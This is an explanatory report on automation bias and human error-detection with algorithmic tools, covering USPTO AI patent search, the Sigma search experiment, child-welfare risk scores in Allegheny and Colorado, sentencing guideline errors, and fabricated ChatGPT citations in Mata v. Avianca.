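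Examiners have complained about time for years. In the 2016 GAO survey, about 70% said they had less time than they needed for a thorough examination. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reports that examiners still put output before quality and cite time pressure. It counts 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office received more than 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, according to IANS's *AI to power patent system overhaul*, a news agency report from March 2026. That is over 50 for each of those examiners.

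### The patent office's AI tools in late 2026

The USPTO's leaders present AI as a remedy for this shortage of time. Its director, John Squires (2026), told Congress in written testimony that the office's fees support investments including AI to improve examination. IANS reports that he also told a House subcommittee that the new systems could find prior art faster, and that some tools produced search results in seconds instead of months. These are an official's claims about speed, and an examiner would be worse informed if a faster search missed the closest patent that a slower one would have found.

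The older tools help examiners search. Examiners have had a "similarity search" for about four years, according to a lawyer's article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. Tools of this type turn a passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for earlier documents with similar numbers, so they don't need the exact word. For example, an application that never says "rubber sleeve" may still lead to the right patents because it describes something soft that surrounds a screw and absorbs vibration.

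This should weaken the simplest trick, renaming a familiar part. It helps much less if the applicant leaves out what the part does, since the tool can only represent what the text contains. According to the article, such tools have not yet fundamentally changed examination.

Examiners can also get around the applicant's wording by searching images, because a drawing of a screw looks like a screw whatever the applicant calls it. In 2025 the office launched DesignVision, which MeriTalk describes as the first AI image search available to examiners of design patents, the patents that protect how a product looks. By May 2026 the office wanted a similar tool for other inventions. Its request to suppliers, quoted in FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*, describes a tool that would supplement the existing search systems, not replace them. Aaron Capron, a patent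 lawyer and former examiner, told FedScoop that some language models have problems with figures and that people draw them in very different ways. An applicant could presumably exploit that variety too.

Generative AI arrived later, and accounts of what examiners may do with it differ by date. At a public session on 29 April 2026, officials said ordinary examiners could not yet use it for official examination work. A summary of the session on Mondaq says supervisory examiners were testing an internal system that might later interpret claims, match them to earlier documents and help analyse novelty and obviousness. The system would give examiners drafts to edit, with links to sources and confidence indicators. The office promised to extend it only if evidence showed that it improved quality and saved time.

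By 23 September, Scout, the office's internal language model, had more than 7,000 regular users, and another tool had summarised over 100,000 applications for examiners. Deborah Stephens, the office's chief information officer, gave these figures in a talk reported in FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*. The summaries had been available for only a few months, according to MeriTalk. The office hoped to use AI to draft office actions but was not yet doing so.

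Examiners now receive machine-written summaries of the applications they examine, but this does not show that they may delegate their legal analysis to a language model. Stephens spoke of summaries and general use of Scout, and did not announce an end to the April restriction. Her count of Scout users covers the whole agency, which employs many people besides patent examiners.

A summary doesn't decide whether an invention is obvious, but it can still mislead an examiner because it comes from the applicant's own text. If the applicant has left out what a part does, the summary will probably leave it out too, or may fill the gap with a plausible guess. An examiner who reads the summary closely and the application quickly may also miss an odd phrase or a detail in a drawing that would have prompted her to search under another name.

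The wording of a request can also introduce errors. The lawyers' summary of the April session, published on Mondaq, warns that a model may give completely different answers to "how can I reject this claim?" and "should I reject this claim?". It adds that the applicant's attorneys may have to catch some of the resulting mistakes. Attorneys have a strong motive to contest a mistaken rejection but little reason to point out a mistaken grant, so this safeguard protects the applicant far better than it protects the public.

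The office's next step is AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with some independence. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reported on 21 October that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, believed agents could shorten review to one year. Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free* (2026), a patent adviser's commentary, says agents would take over routine work but expresses doubt that the office will reach one year across the board. It says the wait can now be as long as five years, though in May FedScoop put the typical wait at nearly two and a half.

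GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, an audit published on 5 November, gives a less hopeful account of the same changes. It reports that the patent office is trying to shrink its backlog by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and expanding their use of AI search tools. The number of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period.

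The office wants fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications. GAO's analysis suggests that it is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and was still 7.6% in the year to August 2026.

These figures matter for error detection because outside vocabulary is associated with experience in the search notes. An office that loses examiners and trains their replacements less may have fewer people who can tell that a search has missed something, just as it asks them to rely more on automated searches. GAO doesn't measure this effect. It bases its warning that quality may suffer on interviews with examiners, their union and former officials, some of whom have an interest in lighter workloads. But the warning is consistent with what Frakes and Wasserman found when examiners had less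 time.

### Showing applicants the search results

In October 2025, the USPTO also announced a pilot that, according to Mondaq, lets applicants request an AI search before an examiner takes up the file. The tool uses the application's description, claims, abstract and classification to list up to ten documents that may be relevant. The applicant can then narrow the claims before formal examination starts.

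An honest applicant who didn't know about the car-engine sleeves can use this to find out early and limit the claim to what is new, which saves the examiner a round of letters. The pilot thus helps with applicants' ignorance, one of the two explanations for missing references.

A publicly available search tool may also help applicants who want to conceal something. Choudhury and colleagues warned in 2020 that it could teach applicants to write around it. With unlimited access to the patent office's own software, a lawyer could submit a draft, see a patent that threatens the application at the top of the results, change "rubber sleeve" to "annular compliance element" and keep rewording until that patent no longer appeared.

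The pilot allows much less than this. The applicant sees the list only after filing, when American law no longer lets him add new matter to the application. He can amend his claims, but he can't replace the description with a vaguer one. He could abandon the application and file a new version, but he would lose his original filing date, and anything published in the meantime could count against him.

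A company that files hundreds of applications a year can learn more, because it can compare the lists it receives and see which kinds of wording bring up which kinds of document. It can learn something useful even from a single list if it knows of a close patent that the tool missed. It would still have a duty to disclose that patent, but Lampe's estimates suggest that companies don't always do so.

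We can't tell from the record studies whether this has happened, because they predate the pilot and included no applicants with access to a tool. New vocabulary alone would be poor evidence of it, since the studies found that most patents in the subclass contained new words long before anyone could see the tool's results. A better test would compare applications filed by the same companies before and after they saw such lists, and check whether their wording had moved away from the closest earlier patents while their inventions had not. Even then, self-selection could skew the results, because companies choose whether to join the pilot, and having something to hide could lead a company either to stay out or to join.

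The Nairobi phone experiment by Björkegren and colleagues gives the warning some support, because participants gamed the rule more successfully when they could see the formula. Patent applicants have far more money at stake, and professionals help them with the wording. But a list of ten documents reveals much less about a search tool than a formula reveals about a scoring rule.

Lawyers publicly advise the opposite. The Mondaq article tells applicants to prepare for AI search by filing detailed descriptions of specific technical improvements, so that they have something to fall back on when the office finds more prior art. Following this advice gives both the tool and the examiner more to search with. A lawyer who had found a way to hide documents from the tool would be unlikely to publish it, so published advice is weak evidence of how common such drafting is.

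## The patent search experiment

Examiners' search notes show that they use words from outside the application, but not whether those words lead to the right document. To test this, Choudhury and colleagues chose an application that the patent office had rejected in 2010 because of one earlier patent, so they already knew which document a search should find. They asked 221 MBA students, who were beginners in patent work, to judge five of the application's claims and cite any prior art against those claims.

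### Two ways of searching

Some of the students used Boolean search, where a query joins words with AND, OR and NOT. To look for the rubber sleeve from the shelf bracket example, a student might type "(sleeve OR grommet) AND rubber AND screw". The program returns exactly the patents that match the query. She adds a condition if it returns 3,000 and removes one if it returns none. The results depend on her choice of words, so if she copies "annular compliance element" from the application, she will miss the earlier sleeves.

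Other students used Sigma, an early machine-learning tool for patent examination. It compares the text of an application with that of earlier patents and lists the most similar ones. The user then decides which of these patents matter. She no longer has to think of the first search terms, but the search begins from words that the applicant chose.

A simple measure of similarity shows how ranking patents by wording can go wrong. It divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the square root of the product of their distinct word counts. Identical vocabularies score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Suppose a claim is reduced to the words "annular", "compliance", "element" and "fastener". An irrelevant patent on a pipe valve that uses the first three words and "valve" scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A patent on a "rubber sleeve" for a "shelf screw" scores 0, although it describes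 the same thing as the claim. Real tools compare much longer texts and use better measures, but any tool that ranks by wording has some version of this problem.

### How the experiment worked

Choudhury and colleagues randomly assigned each student to Boolean search or Sigma. They also randomly chose which students would receive an email with advice from a patent examiner. They made these assignments separately for students with and without a background in computing or engineering, so that the four groups would have similar proportions of each.

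Working with beginners let the researchers assign expertise at random, which they couldn't have done with examiners' years of experience. But "expertise" in this experiment means an email with advice on one application, whereas a working examiner has to realise that she needs the advice and produce it herself.

### What the students found

Students using Sigma cited fewer distinct patents than those using Boolean search, and the patents they cited were closer in wording to the application. Those patents scored about 0.25 on the researchers' measure of similarity, compared with 0.09 for the decisive patent. Sigma was therefore leading students to documents that looked more relevant than the one they needed.

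Sigma users also cited the decisive patent 0.12 fewer times on average than Boolean users. Advice increased the average by 0.21 citations. A student could cite the same patent against several claims, so these differences don't show how many more or fewer students found it. Without advice, no student found the patent with either tool.

These results allow a rough reconstruction of the averages for all four groups. The two groups without advice must both average zero. If the groups were about equal in size, the other two averages must be close to those below.

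| Average citations of the decisive patent | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean search | 0 | about 0.33 |
| Sigma | 0 | about 0.09 |

With about 55 students in each group, this comes to roughly 18 citations from the advised Boolean users and five from the advised Sigma users. A single student who cited the patent against all five claims could account for the entire Sigma figure.

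### Does expertise complement the tool?

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that expertise in the field complements machine learning. In economics, complementarity means that expertise is worth more with the system than without it. For this experiment, the condition would be

(Sigma with advice − Sigma without advice) − (Boolean with advice − Boolean without advice) > 0.

When the outcome is the number of times students cited the decisive patent, the researchers estimate the left-hand side at −0.236, meaning that advice helped Sigma users less than Boolean users. The estimate did not hold up when the researchers added control variables, so it is weak evidence that Sigma makes expertise less valuable, and it does not show that Sigma makes it more valuable.

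The case for complementarity rests on the kind of patents that students cited. Sigma drew its users towards patents worded like the application, and the advice redirected them. Boolean search doesn't rank patents by their similarity to the application, so its users had less of this bias to correct. Expertise complements Sigma in the sense that it makes up for something the tool does badly. In an office that had already adopted Sigma, staff would need knowledge of the field to avoid being misled by similar wording.

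For an office deciding whether to adopt Sigma, the number of people who find the right patent matters more. Moving away from the applicant's wording is useful only if it leads to that patent, and millions of irrelevant patents are also worded differently from the application. Boolean search with advice was the best of the four combinations by this standard. On this evidence, an office that already employed experts would have had no reason to replace its old search system.

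According to the published abstract, users need expertise to find the most relevant prior art when the input is incomplete. The students' results support this claim, but they support it equally for Boolean search. Choudhury and colleagues changed the paper's subtitle from experimental evidence on "productivity complementarities" in the 2018 working paper to experimental evidence on "bias mitigation" in the 2020 article, and the later wording fits the results better.

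The experiment also doesn't show how well Sigma would have done if an office had simply accepted the patents Sigma ranked highest. It compared beginners who had different help, and in every group a person chose which patents to cite.

### Skill with the tool

Most of the students who received advice still did not find the decisive patent. The only people who found it were Sigma users with a background in computing or engineering and Boolean users without such a background.

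Maryland Smith's *Machine Learning Has a Flaw. It's Gullible* (2020), an article from the business school where two of the researchers worked, explains the Sigma result through "vintage-specific skills", which come from familiarity with a particular generation of technology. A student could learn from the examiner's email what to look for, but still had to get Sigma to find it. A patent office might therefore get little from an expert who can't use the new tool well, or from a skilled user who doesn't know the right word.

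The Boolean result is harder to explain, because engineers and programmers should have no trouble with AND and OR. If technical students succeeded with Sigma because they understood the invention better, they should have had an advantage with Boolean search too. The researchers also didn't assign students their backgrounds, so the two kinds of student may have differed in other ways. With so few successes, the pattern could be due to chance. The experiment provides only a little evidence for the reasonable idea that people need skill with a tool before they can apply their expertise through it.

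### One application and one email

The researchers chose the application because its wording differed from that of the decisive patent. This was a sensible way to test whether Sigma's weakness could matter, but it can't show how often it does. If the application had used the same words as the patent, Sigma might have ranked the patent first. An office would need results from a representative set of applications to estimate the tool's error rate.

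Nobody has shown that this applicant was trying to mislead anyone, and he may have described his invention in the words that came naturally. Choudhury and colleagues say only that input incompleteness "may result from strategic behavior", and their argument doesn't depend on his motive. However, no applicant in the experiment had a chance to adapt to the examiner's methods.

In Maryland Smith's article, the researchers say it is "practically impossible" to train the tool to recognise evasive wording, because applicants can keep changing how they write. This is a prediction, since the experiment tested only one fixed application. If applicants do keep changing their wording, experts have an advantage only if they can work out what a strangely described part does, or learn about new tricks faster than engineers can retrain the tool.

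The email is a more serious limitation. The researchers wrote the advice to make the search succeed, so the experiment tests whether a beginner can use a good hint, not how often an examiner would think of one when faced with an unfamiliar application and a plausible list of results. For the break-even condition, it therefore provides very little evidence about an expert's hit rate. It provides even less about the false-alarm rate, because the office had already rejected the application. A confident expert might also point a beginner to an irrelevant document and lead her to reject a claim that deserved a patent.

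The students were also new to both tools. According to the Maryland Smith article, the researchers cautioned that the differences between groups might grow or shrink as people gain practice. Sigma users might learn to distrust lists full of familiar wording, or get used to accepting them.

Repeating the experiment with working examiners and many applications would answer several of these questions, but there seems to be no published replication. Zheng (2025), in *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, cites the experiment but instead uses patent office data and machine-learning predictions to study how examination could improve. Zheng estimates that combining machine learning with human expertise can increase citations to patents by up to 26%. Citations measure how much later patents draw on the ones the office grants, so this estimate doesn't show whether experts notice that a search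 has missed something.

### When experience gets in the way

The students received an expert's knowledge but not an expert's reasons for distrusting a tool. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied workers who had gained their experience on the job. They argue that experience makes people better at judging an algorithm's advice but less willing to take it. The ability to judge advice grows quickly at first and then levels off, while aversion to the algorithm is stronger among experts. Workers with moderate experience should therefore gain the most from a tool.

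They tested this at a large Indian technology company, where 154 IT support workers volunteered to try a new tool for resolving help tickets, the messages in which staff report technical problems. The company had more than 7,000 "runbooks", each containing instructions for one recurring problem. Workers could easily spend half an hour finding the right one. The tool matched the words in a ticket to the runbooks and listed the most likely solutions, much as Sigma matched applications to patents. The worker chose a runbook, corrected details such as the server address, and let the tool carry out the steps.

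Most workers received four tickets to resolve by hand and four nearly identical ones to resolve with the tool. The company randomly decided which set came first and gave them four hours for all eight. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. The organisers made sure the right runbook was always on the list. A worker who didn't trust any suggestion could "release" the ticket for someone to resolve by hand later. Released tickets counted as unresolved.

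Overall, workers resolved about as many tickets with the tool as without it. But workers with up to three years' experience did worse with the tool, and those with ten or more years did about the same. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better.

Both the newest and the most experienced workers often turned down correct suggestions. In 79% of these mistakes, they released the ticket without choosing a runbook. Allen and Choudhury found signs that the two groups had different reasons. The newest workers released harder tickets than the ones they attempted, and colleagues at their level took an average of nine minutes longer on the released tickets. The most experienced workers released tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted. More experienced workers tended to succeed more often on the tickets they attempted, although this result fell just short of statistical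 significance once the researchers accounted for differences between individuals.

Interviews supported this explanation. Newer workers said they didn't know enough to judge the suggestions. Senior workers could often recognise a runbook, but were reluctant to let a program run it based on a short label. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience. Another worried that a runbook might bring down an important server, and thought an inexperienced employee would never consider that risk. Senior staff also expected to be held responsible for the result.

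Allen and Choudhury call this aversion, but some of it may have been good judgement. The experiment measured whether a worker resolved a ticket, not whether the fix damaged something else. If one fix in 500 causes a serious outage, a senior worker could be right to insist on seeing the steps first, even though this lowers her score. The experienced workers may have understood that risk better.

The company couldn't assign experience at random, and it gave different tickets to junior and senior staff. The researchers therefore compared each worker's results with and without the tool, and they found the same pattern among middle-grade staff alone. Their evidence about why workers released tickets is weaker because it compares different people and loses the benefit of the random ordering. They also couldn't tell whether senior workers distrusted the choice of runbook or the tool's ability to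 carry it out. That difference matters for patent search, where the tool only suggests documents and can't crash a server.

The right runbook was always on the list, so the runbook experiment mainly measures how often people reject good suggestions, while the patent experiment used a case where the tool did badly. The two results are compatible, because experienced examiners may be the most likely both to notice that a search has missed the closest patent and to ignore a search that has found it.

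### Search by language models

A modern language model, like the patent office's current Similarity Search, should handle unfamiliar wording better than Sigma. The language model can also suggest search terms. If asked for ordinary names for an "annular compliance element" that fits around a screw, it might suggest "grommet" and "sleeve", which is much of what a helpful examiner could offer by email. If the advised students gained only vocabulary, a language model could now give every examiner the same help.

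But besides other names for a part, an examiner may know that engineers solved the same vibration problem in cars years ago, or that a feature the applicant barely mentions is what makes the device work. A language model may have learned some of this too, but an applicant can still mislead it by leaving out what a part does. The experiment's argument about incomplete input therefore still applies to language models, although we cannot tell from the 2020 figures for Sigma how large the problem is now.

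The USPTO says that Similarity Search also builds its query from the text of the application. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that some of the office's technology groups now require AI-based searching. It also reports that Jamie Holcombe, then the office's chief information officer, credited the tool with 30% of references, and that some examiners question the quality of its results.

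Neither report shows whether the tool finds the decisive documents. A reference counts towards the 30% whether it defeats a claim or only describes something similar, and an examiner might have found it anyway. The examiners' doubts could reflect real failures that they have learned to recognise, or the same aversion that Allen and Choudhury found among senior IT workers. To tell which, the office would have to know which searches had missed a decisive document and compare those results with the examiners' doubts.

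A common way to test patent search tools is to take old applications, treat the documents that examiners cited as the right answers, and count how often the tool ranks them near the top of its list. This is useful for comparing tools on ordinary cases, but it can hide the weakness the 2020 experiment was designed to reveal. Suppose a tool puts the decisive patent in its top ten for 90% of ordinary applications but only 30% of those with misleading wording. If 5% of applications have misleading wording, the tool's overall success rate is 87%, only three percentage points below its rate on ordinary cases. The test also depends on what examiners found. If a disguised application fooled the examiner too, the right document isn't counted as a right answer, and a tool that finds it gets no credit.

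A better test would report results separately for applications whose decisive patent uses very different words from the application. The 2010 application could be one of them, if the tool had no access to the record of its rejection. Researchers could ask examiners to search with and without the tool, and to say when they thought its list had missed something. They would also need cases where the tool had found everything important, to count false alarms.

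The patent office's pilot, which shows applicants an automated search before examination, could eventually provide some real cases. Researchers could compare the documents listed by the search with those an examiner later used to reject the claims. The pilot is still small. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, reports that the office raised its target to at least 3,200 applications and waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March 2026. By 16 April, applicants had filed 169 petitions and the office had granted 76.

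## Known errors in real use: child protection, sentencing and legal citations

The patent experiment depended on one search that the researchers knew would mislead. In Allegheny County, trained hotline workers saw thousands of wrong risk scores because of a database fault. They were making decisions about real families and had no email to guide them.

### The Allegheny County fault

The county's tool contained two statistical models. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again if it did not. Each model gave every child on the call a score from 1 to 20, and the worker saw only the highest score. If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the tool also flagged the case for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to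 override the flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. They excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 referrals, the county's term for reported cases.

The researchers first checked that workers were using the tool, since people who ignore a score can't be misled by it. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

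Workers used the scores but followed them less closely when they were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. The county went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families in this band whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

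Workers had less success with scores that were too high. The highest band was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate overestimated cases. There, they investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged wrongly, so they rejected 43% of the wrong flags and roughly 34% of the correct ones. That gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.2, compared with about 2.1 for the imaginary reviewers at the start of this report. Rejecting a correct flag can still be a good decision, so d′ understates the workers' judgement. But these figures provide little evidence that workers could tell wrong flags from right ones.

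### The 2022 reanalysis

De-Arteaga and colleagues returned to the fault in 2022 with a regression analysis that compared cases with the same recalculated score, allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call. They also reported that, of 10,946 referrals after the tool's introduction, the displayed score was too low in about 53%, too high in 24% and right in 22%. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

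The fault affected the mandatory flags very unevenly.

| Was a flag warranted? | Did one appear? | Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 891 | about 77% |
| Yes | No | 1,958 | about 77% |
| No | No | 8,056 | about 49% |
| No | Yes | 41 | higher than 49%, but very uncertain |

Investigation rates are higher throughout this analysis than in the 2020 paper, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly, but the case counts help in judging the earlier result. If the 57% in the 2020 paper also came from about 41 cases, chance alone could have moved it by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The difference between 57% and 66% is therefore weak evidence that workers resisted wrong flags.

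In the regression, however, the estimated odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for a wrongly flagged case as for a similar case without a flag. Once investigated, the wrongly flagged cases also seemed less likely to lead to services or be reopened, which suggests that some visits were needless. With so few cases, neither result met the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, and they describe a slight tendency towards automation bias.

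Automation bias may be the wrong name for a worker's decision to follow a mistaken flag. To turn away a flagged case, a worker had to persuade a supervisor. She might have read the records, concluded that the flag was a mistake and sent an investigator anyway, because that was easier than arguing or because she didn't want to be responsible if she was wrong. In that case, an easier way to override the flag might change her decision, but better information about the score would not.

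The evidence on missing flags is much stronger. The tool failed to flag more than two-thirds of the cases it should have flagged, but workers investigated those cases as often as the ones it did flag. In the 2020 analysis, they did so even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

After the tool arrived, workers investigated a larger share of the cases that warranted a flag, even among the many where no flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of these unflagged cases still showed fairly high scores on the screen, which may have been warning enough. They also suggest that the tool led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in the records. If so, the tool helped workers even when its output was wrong, and it caused part of what looks like their resistance to it.

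### Why good decisions don't prove detection

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine at the same hotline. A worker gathered information about the family, assessed the risk and wrote a recommendation before running the tool. She then passed the case to a supervisor, who saw both the report and the score and made the final decision.

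A worker who followed this routine had formed her view before she saw the score, so she could keep her recommendation without suspecting that the score was wrong. The supervisor saw the score alongside a finished report and could have done the same.

Some of the difference between 60% and 30% may also reflect how serious the cases were, which any competent worker would have noticed from the call. In the regression, the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high for a family with an underestimated score as for a family with the same recalculated score that the tool had displayed correctly. If workers had only been correcting for the fault, they would have treated the two families alike. The likely explanation is that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so it can only distort the scores of families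 with something on record, and these may have been in more danger than even the correct score implied. They were also more likely to receive services after an investigation, which fits this explanation.

The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because part of the mismatch between the two scores didn't come from the fault. The county may change its record of who the alleged perpetrator is as a case develops, and the recalculation used the later record. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did. But where they did matter, the "correct" score included facts that nobody had when the call came in and that an investigation may have uncovered.

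Even a correctly calculated score would miss some children whom the county ought to visit. The county can reduce the danger to some children with counselling or other help, without taking them away, and a model that predicts foster care is not trained to give these children high scores. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, looked for such children in the hotline's data. They trained a model to predict workers' past decisions and picked out the cases where it was confident and where its confidence did not depend on the habits of one or two workers. They found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained on foster-care placements did not rate as high-risk.

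If the workers were right about those cases, the foster-care model was making errors that recalculating its score can't reveal, and the workers caught them by rejecting the score. But workers can also agree because they share a prejudice, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, and the records don't show whether the agreement came from shared knowledge or shared bias.

### Scoring the workers on the tool's terms

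Cheng and colleagues originally calculated that if the county had let the tool decide alone, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points. However, the tool alone predicted the outcomes it had been trained on with 51.0% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for workers using it.

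The accuracy result changed after the county supplied a newer dataset, which corrected errors in how the records identified children and had a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and found that the tool alone was right for 48.4% of children, and workers with the tool for 50.4%. The gap between Black and white children hardly changed, at about 18 percentage points for the tool and 7 for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the tool or the workers are more accurate.

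A few decisions about how to clean a spreadsheet could have led an institution that read only the first version to conclude that its staff were making a good tool worse. Both versions also measure workers by how well they anticipate foster care and repeat reports, which the workers weren't trying to predict. An investigation can also change whether a child later enters care, so the outcome used to evaluate the decision partly depends on that decision.

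Interviews and observation show that workers instead weighed all the information about a family together and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post about the research, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought it irrelevant that someone had been in prison ten years earlier. Criminal history was one of the tool's inputs, so this worker had a reason to discount some high scores. That reason was a disagreement about which facts matter, and it would have applied to those scores whether or not the queries were working.

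### How teams explain away a score

The hotline studies infer what workers thought from what they decided. Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, provide more direct evidence because a team there discusses each report aloud. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. In a randomly chosen subset of the meetings, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The county told teams to discuss the report and reach an initial view before opening the score.

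When the score matched the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. Workers considered mid-range scores useless because they had to choose between two options, and an 8 or a 12 didn't point clearly to either. When a score conflicted with their view, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to the past or to alcohol, or didn't account for the family's present circumstances. One team turned away a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the parents' old drug problems.

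High scores changed the team's decision only twice. In one case, the team had decided to turn away an unclear allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to argue against dismissing the child's cuts so easily. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues already dealing with the family, so the team alerted those colleagues. Across the transcripts, there was no statistical relationship between the scores and the decisions.

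Many of the workers' objections were reasonable because the score left out the current report, but they would have sounded just as reasonable if the score had been right. Nobody knows which of these scores were wrong, so the transcripts can't be used to calculate what share of the wrong scores the workers caught. They do show that the workers' approach would correct many errors, even though the workers would detect almost none of them.

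The workers did have some of the knowledge needed to detect errors. They often guessed the score before opening it, and they expected a family with many earlier reports to score highly. One said the tool had a problem if a case involving a child's death did not get a high score. A fault like Allegheny's, which hid families' histories from the model, would have produced this kind of unexpected score.

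However, some workers wrongly assumed that the Douglas County model used parents' criminal records, which the workers could see in their own files. A worker who believed this could suspect a fault when a parent's long criminal record failed to raise the score, or could accept a faulty high score because the record seemed to explain it. The county gave all the workers three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

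### When the score helps without being followed

*Better Together?* reports a randomised trial which suggests that such a tool can be useful even if teams rarely change their minds. For 17 months from November 2020, teams in another Colorado county could see a similar score only for randomly selected families. The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, though this result fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance. A combined measure of harm from hospital records was also lower, by a small but statistically significant amount.

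Teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Notes of their discussions suggest that teams with the score talked more about matters it didn't cover, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed, which may be how it helped. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases. *Better Together?* proposes that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the present allegation. This resembles the suggestion that the Allegheny tool changed what workers looked for.

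The two Colorado counties also used the score at different points. In Douglas County the team formed a view and then opened the score. In the trial county someone read out the caller's allegations, a team member looked up the score, and the team then deliberated until everyone agreed. Seeing the score before the discussion can shape the questions a team asks, whereas a team that sees it afterwards mostly tries to explain it. The order may also affect how teams handle errors, because people who have already made up their minds are hard to sway, whether the score is right or wrong. No study has compared the two arrangements directly, and the counties differed in other ways, so this is conjecture. There are also too few Douglas County transcripts to rule out an effect as small as the one in the trial.

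Before the trial, the managers had trained their staff on cases where the score would be misleading. For example, a child with no history may get a very low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which the law requires staff to investigate. The score may also be high for a child with a long history when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Training can prepare workers for predictable errors like these, but it can do little to prepare them for errors caused by a broken query.

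The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. They had to estimate this statistically because the county could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide whom to investigate. The trial therefore provides more direct evidence for giving workers a score than against letting the score decide. It does not measure how many wrong scores the teams rejected, because the researchers had no list of wrong scores.

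### Miscalculated sentences

The hotline workers were good at catching cases whose scores were too low but showed little ability to resist flags that were wrongly high. A study of judges in Maryland suggests that experts are not generally better at catching underestimates.

Sentencing guidelines are an algorithm that people can work out on paper. They turn facts about the crime and the offender into a recommended sentence, which the judge may depart from. People sometimes make mistakes in the calculation, which researchers can find by redoing it. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used such mistakes to study how far the recommendations influenced judges. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were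 mistakenly high.

Hotline workers corrected scores that were mistakenly low, while judges went along with mistakenly low recommendations. Perhaps each group checked most carefully when following the output risked the mistake it most wanted to avoid. Hotline workers dread leaving a child in danger, and a needless visit, though unpleasant for the family, is less likely to end in tragedy. Judges may already think the guidelines are too harsh, so that a mistakenly low recommendation would look about right to them and a mistakenly high one would stand out. The Douglas County teams similarly scrutinised only the scores they disagreed with.

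If this is right, how often a reviewer catches errors depends on whether the errors match what she already believes, and an institution can't assume that staff who resist one kind of error will resist its opposite. But the studies don't show why people resist an error. A judge who discounts a high recommendation may have noticed the arithmetic error, or he may think the sentence is too long for this offender. The same question arises when judges override bail scores, where there is no correct calculation for comparison.

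### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer who asks a language model for precedents may get a case name, a citation and a convincing quotation from a decision that no court ever made. This error ought to be far easier to catch, because the lawyer can look the case up in a few minutes without having to predict the future or weigh competing evidence. If the case isn't in any legal database, it almost certainly doesn't exist.

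Lawyers have nevertheless filed such citations many times. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT in a brief they filed in a New York federal court. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who could not find them either. He fined the claimant's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

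The lawyer who did the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had checked one of the cases in the brief by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. A colleague then signed the brief without reading the cases, because he trusted the research. Both men could have caught the error before filing, but neither consulted a source independent of the model.

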